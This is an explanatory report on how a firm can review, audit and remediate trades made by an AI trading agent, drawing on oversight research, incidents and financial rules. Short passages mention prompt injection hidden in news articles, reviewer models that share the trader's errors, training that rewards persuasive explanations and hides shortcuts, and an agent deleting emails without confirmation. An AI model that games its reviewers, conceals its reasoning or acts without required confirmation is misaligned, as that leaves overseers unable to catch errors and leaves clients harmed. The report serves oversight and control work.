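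People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers containing planted errors scored significantly lower than those who could consult error-free ones.

Gaudeul and colleagues studied hiring and lending decisions by 1,411 professionals. They gave some a recommender that used applicants' gender and nationality, gave others one that didn't, and told participants which kind they had. The professionals followed both kinds equally often, in 55% of cases, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

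Clients who approve trades are open to the same influence. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 pension savers either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation for a hypothetical balance. Of the 81% who changed their portfolios, 95% moved towards the recommendation they received. Adding a short reason made no detectable difference.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to post-trade review. Twelve employees of a technology firm checked tasks that an AI agent had already finished. The agent had got half of them wrong. The employees took about four minutes per task and could use a browser. They judged 73% of the tasks correctly with the agent's ordinary activity log, and 77% with a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

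The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so that small gain did not come from catching more errors. With the new display, they were also more confident about the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The sample is tiny, but a firm shouldn't assume that a tidier review screen makes its reviewers more accurate.

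People are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 publications on this effect. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, though their ability to tell a target from a harmless item hardly changed. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

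The smaller experiments reported larger effects, which may reflect publication bias. The experiments also used scans, bags and letters on a screen, so a reviewer working through seven written tests may be less affected. But someone who has passed 90 trades in a row still has good reason to expect the next one to pass.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models often agree with people about financial and compliance work. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and a DeepSeek model judged 3,000 responses from financial language models and agreed on 91.6%. One of the researchers then labelled 504 of the responses without seeing either verdict. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%. When they disagreed with the researcher, DeepSeek tended to be stricter and Claude more lenient, so a firm worried about missed exceptions would prefer DeepSeek.

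*EADC* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between an AI judge's scores and a legal expert's on 36 compliance answers. Agreement was lower on personalised advice. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), AI judges and 15 people with finance or investment experience preferred the same response 78.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Agreement is a poor measure of a reviewer whose job is to find rare faults. If 1% of trades are exceptions, a model that passes every trade matches a perfect reviewer on 99% of them.

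*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured detection by comparing an automated quality check with a full human reading of an AI agent's conversations as it took food and drink orders. The check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. The faults it missed usually spanned several messages, such as an order placed without a clear confirmation. A trading equivalent is the ten $1,200 purchases that together broke the cap on ROAR.

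The AI judge had recorded many of these problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about confirmations or the contents of the shopping cart. But its scoring form had no category for them, so it filed 113 under "brand voice", and the pass/fail check for each conversation did not use the scores. A trading firm can avoid this by requiring a separate verdict on each test, sending every failure to a person, and giving the AI judge the account's other recent trades.

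### When the reviewer makes the trader's mistakes

Suppose an agent reads about a non-binding agreement, mistakes it for a firm contract and buys ROAR. A reviewer built on the same model may well make the same mistake and pass the trade. An attacker could also mislead both by hiding an instruction in the article.

Suppose 400 of the month's 20,000 trades are exceptions. An AI reviewer that catches 80% of them misses 80. If it catches 80% of faults that people invent but only 40% of its own model's mistakes, it could miss as many as 240.

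Reviewing trades with another developer's model should reduce shared mistakes but not eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same developer or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

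A vote among several models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong one. Cheaper specialised judges don't solve the problem either, since those tested in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) made many of the same errors as language models.

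The firm should treat disagreement between models as a reason for a person to look at the trade, as *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends, but should never treat agreement as proof that the models are right. The reviewing model should assess the trade from the saved documents before it is given the trading agent's explanation.

### Planted cases

To find out how many exceptions reviewers miss, the firm needs test cases whose faults it already knows. It can copy real decision records and introduce faults, such as a position above the cap, a missing approval, or an article that is a year old. It then mixes these copies into the sample so that reviewers can't recognise them. The firm must keep the copies inside the review system and exclude them when it calculates the exception rate.

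Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted exceptions over a quarter. Their detection rate is 80%, with an exact 95% interval from 66% to 90%. To measure false alarms, the firm also needs trades it knows are good, perhaps because two senior reviewers have examined them closely. If reviewers wrongly flag 2 of 200 of these trades, the false-alarm rate is 1%, with an interval from 0.1% to 3.6%.

Planted cases can also make reviewers more alert. Airports project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to train and monitor screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with people searching for a T or an O among similar letters. In an experiment with 81 participants, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter they planted often and from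 66.9% to 69.9% for the one they planted rarely, though the smaller rise could be chance. If a firm plants only breaches of position limits, its reviewers may get better only at finding those.

Becker and colleagues recommend telling people at once when they miss a planted target. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because most of it confirmed that nothing was there. For trade review, a sensible compromise is to tell reviewers promptly when they miss a planted case, but not to congratulate them on each correct pass.

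### Two blind reviews and Cohen's kappa

Planted cases show only whether reviewers find faults that somebody thought to invent. For real trades, the firm can have two people review the same trade without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose they do this for 200 trades:

| | Reviewer B: exception | Reviewer B: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: exception | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reviewer A: pass | 6 | 184 | 190 |
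| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

They agree on 190 trades, or 95%. But both pass nearly everything, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Reviewer A flags 5% of trades and B flags 6%. By chance, they would both flag 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% and both pass 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%, so they would agree on 89.6%. They actually agreed on 95%, which gives a kappa of (0.95 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896), or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The reviewers agreed on only 6 of the 16 trades that at least one of them flagged, so 0.52 describes their agreement better than 95% does. The two AI judges in *Damage Predicts Recovery* had a kappa of 0.76.

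A third person should settle the ten disagreements and record the reasons, since several may come from one vague test. If all 16 flagged trades turn out to be exceptions, the firm can estimate how many both reviewers missed. B found 6 of A's 10, which suggests B catches about 60%. B's 12 would then be 60% of 20 exceptions, so about four are still undetected. This estimate assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and it is too low if some exceptions are hard for everyone to spot.

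Kappa has the same weakness, because two reviewers who misunderstand a rule in the same way can still score 1. It also matters whose agreement a kappa measures. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) reports values of 0.64 to 0.84 as evidence that AI judges match financial professionals, but describes them as averages across pairs of human experts, so they may only show that the experts agreed with each other.

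If reviewing every sampled trade twice is too expensive, the firm can give a random share of passed trades to a second reviewer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has found some firms doing this with closed alerts. The second reviewer shouldn't know that the trades have already passed. The firm should combine the results of many months, because if one passed trade in 200 is a missed exception, a second review of 50 passed trades will find no missed exceptions 78% of the time.

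### Correcting the exception rate for reviewer error

Reviewers flag real exceptions that they catch and good trades that they misjudge. The share they flag is therefore:

flagged rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and researchers now use it to correct for AI judges' errors, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). If reviewers catch 80% of exceptions and wrongly flag 1% of good trades, a flagged rate of 3% means a true rate of (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. In 20,000 trades, that is about 506 exceptions. Reviewers would catch 405 of them and wrongly flag 195 good trades, for a total of 600 flagged trades, or 3%.

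| Reviewers flag | Corrected exception rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 2% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 5.1% |

If reviewers flag 1% of trades, every flagged trade could be a false alarm. Near 5%, false alarms and missed exceptions almost cancel out, and above that the flagged rate understates the true rate of exceptions.

When exceptions are rare, the correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which 200 good trades are too few to measure precisely. If 3% of trades are flagged, the corrected rate would be 3.6% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but 1.3% with a false-alarm rate of 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the false-alarm rate and the sample.

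*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is for very poor reviewers. If a reviewer catches 10% of exceptions and flags 5% of good trades, each extra percentage point in the share of trades flagged raises the estimate by 20 points. If a reviewer flags nothing, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' batches, no formula can recover the true rate.

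Removing the false alarms is usually easier. Suppose reviewers flag 30 of 1,000 sampled trades and a careful second review confirms 20. The confirmed rate is 2%, and dividing it by the 80% detection rate gives 2.5% again, without using an uncertain false-alarm figure. The firm should send planted cases through both reviews, because the second reviewer may also reject real exceptions.

The firm should do this separately for each stratum. It found one exception among the routine trades it reviewed and projected that to 95 across the month. It needs to confirm that exception, because at a 1% false-alarm rate, 200 good trades would produce two false alarms on average. If the exception is real, dividing 95 by 80% raises the estimate to about 119.

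Real exceptions may be subtler than planted ones. Reviewers who catch 80% of planted cases might catch only 50% of real ones, in which case the confirmed rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 4%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns similarly about error rates measured on a convenient set of test cases. Past exceptions that reviewers missed at first make good models for new planted cases.

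### Whether human review becomes a formality

A common objection is that people end up approving whatever the machine produces. Cahill warns that when a compliance analyst relies on an AI-generated summary without checking it, the human checkpoint "may become a formality rather than a control". The experiments on automation bias strongly support this objection, particularly where a person has to approve every trade.

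Workload is part of the reason. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day for approval with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the person is tired and used to approving, so sending more actions can make the system less safe. If one employee at the hypothetical firm had to approve all 950 daily trades, they would have 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Reviewing a sample of 400 trades a month at half an hour each takes 200 hours, which is less than five hours per working day for each of two reviewers.

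A reviewer should record a verdict on each test before opening the AI reviewer's opinion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that people rely less on an AI system's advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Each claim in the AI reviewer's opinion should link to the relevant passage of the saved article, because explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it.

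Warnings can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other model families reasoned significantly better. A similar signal could still show a trade reviewer green for a bad trade if all the models make the same mistake.

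Flagging a trade shouldn't take more effort than passing it. Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer figures when a rejection meant extra work, and a compliance analyst who has to write a two-page report for every exception has the same incentive to let trades pass. The firm could require the same short evidence for a pass as for a failure, and have someone other than the analyst write the report.

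*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or for reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less. Speed alone is weak evidence, since participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 55 seconds both on figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. Planted cases are a more direct check, because a reviewer who passes everything will catch none of them. If reviewers catch only 10 of 50 planted cases, the firm should cut their workload or change the procedure, and stop using their clean results as evidence that the agent is safe.

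## What to do when a trade fails review

When a reviewer marks a trade as an exception, the firm has nine things to do:

1. Confirm the exception.
2. Grade its severity.
3. Decide whether the agent keeps trading.
4. Find the cause.
5. Run a look-back, which is a search of past trades for others affected by the same cause.
6. Repay clients' losses.
7. Change the agent, or the control that let the trade through.
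8. Test the change.
9. Record who made each decision.

If the fault may be harming clients at that moment, the firm should stop the agent before doing anything else.

Suppose that on 4 December 2026 a reviewer at the hypothetical firm opens a randomly chosen trade from 17 November. The agent had decided to put $7,000 of a client's $150,000 account into ROAR. Its price feed, which was meant to supply live quotes, returned the previous day's close of $50.00, so the agent sent a market order for 140 shares. ROAR had jumped overnight, and the order filled at $56.00. The client paid $7,840, or 5.2% of the account, which exceeded the 5% cap on a holding. The pre-trade control used the same feed, so it calculated 4.7% and let the order through.

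### Confirming and grading the exception

A second reviewer should check the trade without seeing the first verdict, using prices from an outside source. The reviewer also has to separate errors from investments that merely turned out badly. *Dealing with Investment Errors* (Helm and Johnson, 2013) lists the usual errors: the wrong security or amount, the wrong account, a purchase that the client's guidelines forbid, a sale entered as a purchase, and a misallocated trade. An unwise investment decision does not by itself breach an adviser's duty. The ROAR order was an error both because it was for the wrong amount and because it broke the cap.

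The firm should then give the exception two grades, one for the harm done and one for the harm the same fault could do before anybody stopped it. These cut-offs are only a starting point:

| Grade | Harm done | Harm possible |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No account lost more than 0.1% of its value | One account could lose up to 1% |
| Medium | The worst-hit account lost between 0.1% and 1% | Up to ten accounts could lose up to 5% each |
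| High | An account lost more than 1% | More than ten accounts, more than 5% of any account, or no known limit |

With the right price, the agent would have bought 125 shares. By 4 December ROAR trades at $52.00, so the 15 extra shares have cost the client $60, or 0.04% of the account, which is low harm. The possible harm is high because every account depends on the same feed, and if a stock had doubled overnight, the agent would have spent twice what it intended. The possible harm would be just as high if ROAR had risen and the client had made money.

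Some regulators don't require full correction of small errors. In Circular 24/856, Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, sets the threshold for errors in a fund's calculated value at 0.2% for money market funds, 0.5% for bond and mixed funds, and 1% for stock funds. Below these levels, the cost of recalculating and compensating investors isn't justified, but the fund must still fix the source of the error. The thresholds do not apply to breaches of investment rules, according to Ganado's *Reform of Circular CSSF 02/77 on NAV calculation errors and investment breaches*, so they wouldn't justify ignoring a holding above its cap.

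### Rules for stopping the agent

Managers will find it hard to stop an agent that is making money. The firm should therefore write its stopping rules before the agent starts trading, and leave profit out of them:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| A trade without authority, an unexplained change to the live system, or high possible harm with no working control against it | Stop all trading |
| A task's exception rate is above 3% even at the lower end of its 95% interval | Stop that task |
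| The CUSUM chart reaches its alarm level | A person approves every trade until the firm finds the cause |
| Both grades are low | Keep trading and fix the cause within a month |

Under these rules, the firm stops the agent on 4 December, because the control that should catch a stale price relies on the same faulty feed. The rules for stopping an agent are the same whether it is up or down 20% for the year.

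Someone outside the trading business should be able to stop the agent at any hour without anyone else's approval. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes clear shutdown authority as one of the practices FINRA suggests in its 2027 oversight report. FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of trading systems altogether. A firm whose agent trades has given up that protection, so it depends more on being able to shut the agent down.

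The firm should also define "stop" to mean blocking new orders, canceling unfilled ones, and putting a named person in charge of the positions. If the agent was about to sell a holding that had become too large, stopping it leaves the client with the risk until somebody else makes the sale.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Some faults cause damage long before a reviewer could draw a sample. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed stocks, lost control of the router that sent its orders to the market. The router was conventional software, not AI. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

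Knight had installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers because a technician missed one. The eighth server still held code for a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the marker that had once switched that feature on. When orders with this marker arrived, the eighth server ran the old code, which kept sending orders without counting the shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

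From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the old feature. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the open, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that positions were building up, but it did not display the limits and could not block orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control.

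Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running the old code too. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

Even a daily review would have started hours too late, so the hypothetical firm needs automatic stops as well as rules for its reviewers. Its agent normally makes about 950 trades a day, worth roughly $1 million in total. A program could halt the agent after 50 orders in a minute, or once the day's trades reach $2 million, without anyone first working out what has gone wrong.

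### Finding the cause

The Australian financial regulator, ASIC, tells firms in *Consumer remediation* (2022) to ask why and how a failure happened, and warns that it may have several causes. For the ROAR order, the firm can work backwards. The agent bought too many shares because it had an old price. The price was old because the feed's connection had dropped and the firm's software had filled the gap with the last saved quote and a new time stamp. A programmer had added this behaviour on 12 October to keep the agent running through short outages. The pre-trade control missed the problem because it used the same feed.

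The AI model may not have caused the error. To check, the firm replays the decision ten times with the correct price. The agent orders 125 shares every time, so retraining the model would not have fixed the problem.

Lost memory caused a recent mistaken transfer. In February 2026, OpenAI employee Nik Pash launched Lobstar Wilde, an experimental crypto-trading agent, with $50,000. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave it 5% of the supply. On 22 February, the agent tried to send a small tip to a stranger and instead sent all its tokens, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026).

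SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* summarises Pash's published technical explanation. The agent's session crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash prevented the software from saving the agent's recent memory. After a restart, the agent still had its long-term notes but no longer knew that it owned about 52 million tokens. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, assumed that all 52 million came from the new purchase, and gave them away. The tokens were worth about $441,000 at market prices, but the recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000.

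This was a transfer, not a trade, and the technical details come only from Pash. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. Still, the fault resembles Knight's. One part of Knight's order system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. In both cases, comparing the amount going out with the amount intended would have caught the error.

An agent can lose an instruction partway through a task. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting on her email. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and started deleting messages. An investigator should therefore check the model's input at the time of the decision as well as its starting prompt.

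### Searching for other affected trades

Once the firm knows the cause, it can search for every order the fault affected instead of reviewing a larger sample. The fault began on 12 October, so the search covers about 37,000 trades. The firm uses the feed's connection log to find every outage and every order the agent placed during one. It also checks the prices the agent used for all other orders against an outside source, in case the log missed an outage.

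The search finds 180 orders. In 110 of them, the price had barely moved, so the correct quote would have led to the same number of shares. Another 41 were too large and 20 were too small. The last nine were limit orders that never filled because the agent had priced them from old quotes. These nine don't appear in the broker's list of trades, so the firm has to search its orders as well.

All 171 completed trades fail the information test, including those that did no harm. Another random sample of 300 would probably have included only one or two of them, with a 25% chance of including none. The estimated exception rate excludes these 171 trades, as it does trades flagged by alerts.

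The hypothetical firm should also check when the problem began. In an invented example from ASIC, an advice firm samples an adviser's files from each year since 2014 and finds bad advice only from 2018. The hypothetical firm can likewise test some outages from before 12 October. It should also find out what else uses the feed, since the same outdated prices may have gone into clients' account statements.

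### Working out what clients are owed

The usual aim is to put clients where they would have been without the error. ASIC makes this its guiding principle, and Helm and Johnson find the same idea in US trust law. They also cite a letter in which SEC staff said that a manager who makes an error in placing a trade must pay to correct it. A contract can limit this liability. If the feed's supplier contributed to the fault, the firm should still pay its clients first and then seek compensation from the supplier.

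For the ROAR client, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The client has 140 shares and should have 125, so 15 are excess. They cost 15 × $56.00 = $840.
2. The firm sells them on 4 December for 15 × $52.00 = $780, a loss of $60.
3. The $840 would otherwise have earned interest as cash. At 4% a year, 17 days' interest is $1.56.
4. The firm pays $61.56, plus any fees for the sale.

The result depends heavily on what the agent would have done with the right price. If the client's instruction had been to buy only below $52.00, the agent should have bought nothing on 17 November, so all 140 shares would be excess and the loss would be $560 before interest. If the evidence is unclear, ASIC wants firms to give the client the benefit of the doubt.

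There is some disagreement about whether compensation should fall when markets do. Under the "total return" approach that Helm and Johnson describe, compensation rises or falls with what the money would have earned if properly invested. If the $840 would have gone into a fund that lost 5%, the payment would drop by $42. In one of its examples, ASIC approves of an adviser that refused to make such deductions when it refunded fees. For sums this small, the firm would do better to follow that example than to argue with clients about hypothetical investments.

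Losses in one account can't be cancelled by gains in another. These are three of the affected accounts, before interest:

| Account | Effect of the fault | Result by 4 December | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 ROAR shares too many | Lost $60 | $60 |
| B | 30 shares too many of a stock that rose $3.00 | Gained $90 | $0 |
| C | 20 shares too few of a stock that rose $4.00 | Missed a gain of $80 | $80 |
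| Total | | Net loss of $50 | $140 |

A firm that netted the three results would pay $50, which isn't enough to repay even A. The $90 belongs to B and doesn't compensate A or C. Courts have generally allowed netting when an error relates to a single transaction, according to Helm and Johnson. If A's order had filled in two parts, one at a gain and one at a loss, it would be fair to combine them.

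The firm should pay all affected clients without asking them to apply. But customers who connect their own agents to a brokerage may get nothing. Finder reviewed five platforms' disclosures and found that all of them place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. US investor-protection insurance covers assets that go missing when a brokerage fails, not an agent's mistakes.

### Changing the controls and testing the change

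Blocking all orders when the feed is down may not prevent the next trade on a stale price, because that price may be stale for a different reason. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend test with artificial data, and one of its desks kept using the data when trading began on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight didn't consider broadly whether it could block erroneous orders from any system, and it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

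The hypothetical firm should therefore add a general control along with the specific one. The pre-trade control gets its own price feed and blocks an order if the two feeds differ by more than 2%. The general control is a separate program that compares what each trade cost with what the agent meant to spend. The ROAR purchase cost 12% more than intended, so a 5% tolerance would have caught it whatever the cause.

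To test the repair, the firm replays all 180 orders with the feed disconnected and checks that none gets through. It also runs the new control on the other orders since 12 October. If the control would have blocked 74 good orders, or about two a day, staff can check those by hand. The tests should use accounts and documents as large as the real ones, since Yue's agent failed only on the full inbox. The firm can then restart the agent on a tenth of its accounts for a week.

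Engineers will also want to use the exceptions to improve the agent, so the firm should hold some back for testing. Suppose it has 40 stale-price cases and gives 20 to the engineers, who edit the prompt until the agent refuses to trade in all 20. Reviewers then run the other 20, which include sales and smaller price differences, and the agent refuses in only 11. The new prompt works on the engineers' examples but doesn't make the agent check prices reliably. If the engineers had seen all 40 cases, the agent might have scored perfectly on them and the firm would have missed this problem.

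Training a model on reviewers' verdicts is riskier, because it rewards anything that gets a trade past the reviewers, including a more persuasive explanation. In Google's small training run, pressure on the model's written reasoning made it mention fewer of its shortcuts. Findings are safest to use in pre-trade controls, because a fixed rule can't learn to win reviewers' approval. If the firm does train on verdicts, it should test the model with different reviewers and new cases.

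### Recording who decided

For each exception, the firm should record who confirmed it, who graded it, who stopped or restarted the agent, and who approved the payments, along with the time and reasons for each action. The file should also note any report the firm must file with its regulators.

The people who built the system should not control these decisions. In June 2009, senior managers at the investment group AXA Rosenberg learned of a coding error that had disabled a key part of their model's risk management, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud*. A senior official told others to keep quiet about it instead of disclosing and fixing it. Another executive wanted to tell the group's chief executive, according to the SEC's *AXA Rosenberg*. The firms eventually paid a $25 million penalty and compensated clients $217 million for their losses.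 Barr Rosenberg, who had created the model, paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry to settle the SEC's charges over the concealment.

A deadline in the file also makes slower failures visible. Two Sigma took more than four years to address weaknesses that employees had recognised in its models. If the ROAR fault is still open after a month, the file should go to someone senior to the person responsible for fixing it.

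## What supervisors require and how they audit from outside

A supervisor who visits the hypothetical firm will probably start with its exception files, because they show whether anyone acted on the reviews. The supervisor will then compare the firm's procedures with the rules. The main US, EU and UK rules on supervising trades predate today's AI agents and don't mention AI, so a lot depends on how supervisors interpret them.

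### Rule 3110

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires a US brokerage to have written procedures for a registered principal (a supervisor registered with FINRA) to review all of the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing.

A firm can still use sampling, because paragraph .05 of the supplementary material lets it skip the detailed review of each transaction if it has a reasonably designed risk-based system. The system must give the firm enough information to focus on the areas with "the greatest numbers and risks of violation". The hypothetical firm's plan seems to meet this standard, since software checks every trade and people review all the exceptional ones and a sample of the rest. A firm that reviewed only alerts would struggle to show where violations were most numerous, because it would not have reviewed any other trades.

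The rule also bars supervisors from supervising themselves, their bosses, or anyone who sets their pay. A firm too small to comply must document why. The head of the desk that runs an AI agent might set a reviewer's pay, so whoever reviews the agent's trades shouldn't report to that person.

The firm must review its businesses at least once a calendar year, and its review of each office must include periodically examining customer accounts for irregularities or abuses. It must keep the written inspection reports for at least three years.

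Paragraph (d) adds a narrower duty to look for insider trading and manipulation, and to investigate suspicious trades promptly. It covers the firm's own accounts, those of its staff and their close family, and accounts for which staff have authority to make investment decisions. If employees control the agent that trades for clients, the last category arguably includes every client account.

For emails and other communications, a firm's evidence of review must identify the reviewer, the item, the date and any action taken on a significant problem. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". The same standard would work well for trades. A log showing that an approver had a ROAR order open for twelve seconds is poor evidence that they reviewed it.

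### The Market Access Rule

The SEC brought its case against Knight Capital under the Market Access Rule, which applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar system, or that give others such access. The rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades.

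The sixty $100 orders for ROAR would be a good test of a duplicate control. A control that compares orders placed within the same second would let them all through, while one that counts identical orders over an hour would stop most of them. The rule uses the phrase "a short period of time" without defining it, so the broker has to choose the period and be able to justify it.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. It may assign some of the regulatory checks to a customer only if that customer is also a registered broker, and the assigning broker remains responsible for them. An AI vendor's built-in limits therefore can't replace the broker's own.

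The broker must review at least once a year whether the controls work, and document the review. Its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 report, says examiners found firms that had no record of which systems and thresholds their yearly review covered. Others relied on vendors' tools without understanding them, or did no post-trade reviews for manipulation.

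Better firms test whether their blocks actually trigger. Some also check the reasons staff gave for releasing orders that a soft block had held. (A soft block is a warning that staff can override.)

In its list of practices, FINRA suggests that a control that can't get one price could use another, such as the previous day's close. This needs care, because an unlabelled substitute of this kind led the hypothetical firm's agent to buy 15 too many ROAR shares. A firm that allows substitutes should label them and set tighter limits on any order that depends on one.

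### RTS 6 in the EU and the UK

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets the rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explains which trading counts as algorithmic in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Trading counts if a computer determines any detail of the order beyond where to send it, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or for how much, even if a person approves the order. An algorithm that only tells a trader about an opportunity doesn't count, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either. So an agent that proposes buying 180 ROAR shares at a set price would seem to be covered even if someone approves every order,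 while one that only describes ROAR as cheap would not.

While a firm is sending orders, Article 16 requires it to monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code in real time for signs of disorder. The text in the FCA Handbook specifically includes clients' trading. The monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of the event.

Article 17, on post-trade controls, requires the firm to continuously monitor its exposure and reconcile its own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and clearing firms. Market-abuse surveillance is separate and can be slower, but according to a recital in the FCA Handbook, it should generate alerts by the following day.

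Article 9 of RTS 6 requires a yearly self-assessment and a validation report. The firm has to evaluate its algorithms and strategies, governance, business continuity plans and overall compliance. ESMA wants the self-assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether the firm complies with each. The risk management function has primary responsibility for it, internal audit reviews it where applicable, and senior management approves it.

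ESMA recommends that national regulators check how firms deal with AI in this assessment. It expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A fixed baseline helps to detect this kind of gradual drift. Good reasons to retest include retraining a model, replacing a data feed and changing vendors. ESMA (2026) made clear on publication that the briefing is not binding.

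RTS 6 is mainly about keeping markets orderly. A firm could comply with all three articles without checking whether a purchase suited the client, which other EU rules cover.

### When the customer brings the agent

The duties are clearest when a firm runs its own agent. They are less clear when a customer connects a chatbot to an ordinary brokerage account:

| Duty | Firm's own agent | Customer's own agent |
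|---|---|---|
| Rule 3110, transaction review | Applies | Applies to the trades; how far the broker must examine the agent is disputed |
| Rule 3110, paragraph (d) | Applies to the firm's own accounts and arguably to clients' | Applies if the account belongs to staff or their close family |
| Market Access Rule | Applies if the firm has or provides market access | Same |
| RTS 6 | Applies | Applies under direct electronic access; otherwise unsettled |

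Rule 3110 partly supports Robinhood's disclaimer that it does not supervise outside agents, because the duty to supervise people covers only those associated with the broker. But the duty to review transactions covers the firm's whole securities business, including orders from a customer's chatbot. Robinhood could accept this and still deny that it has to check whether the agent followed the customer's wishes. The House Democrats' question about supervision concerns whether Robinhood must make that check.

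FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral. The natural reading is that an agent's order should get at least the same review as one the customer typed. That review would check for manipulation but would not compare the order with a prompt the broker has never seen.

The scope of the Market Access Rule is less open to dispute because it covers access for "a customer or any other person", whatever software they use. If a retail broker sends its orders to a dealer that trades on the exchange, the dealer's controls apply to those orders.

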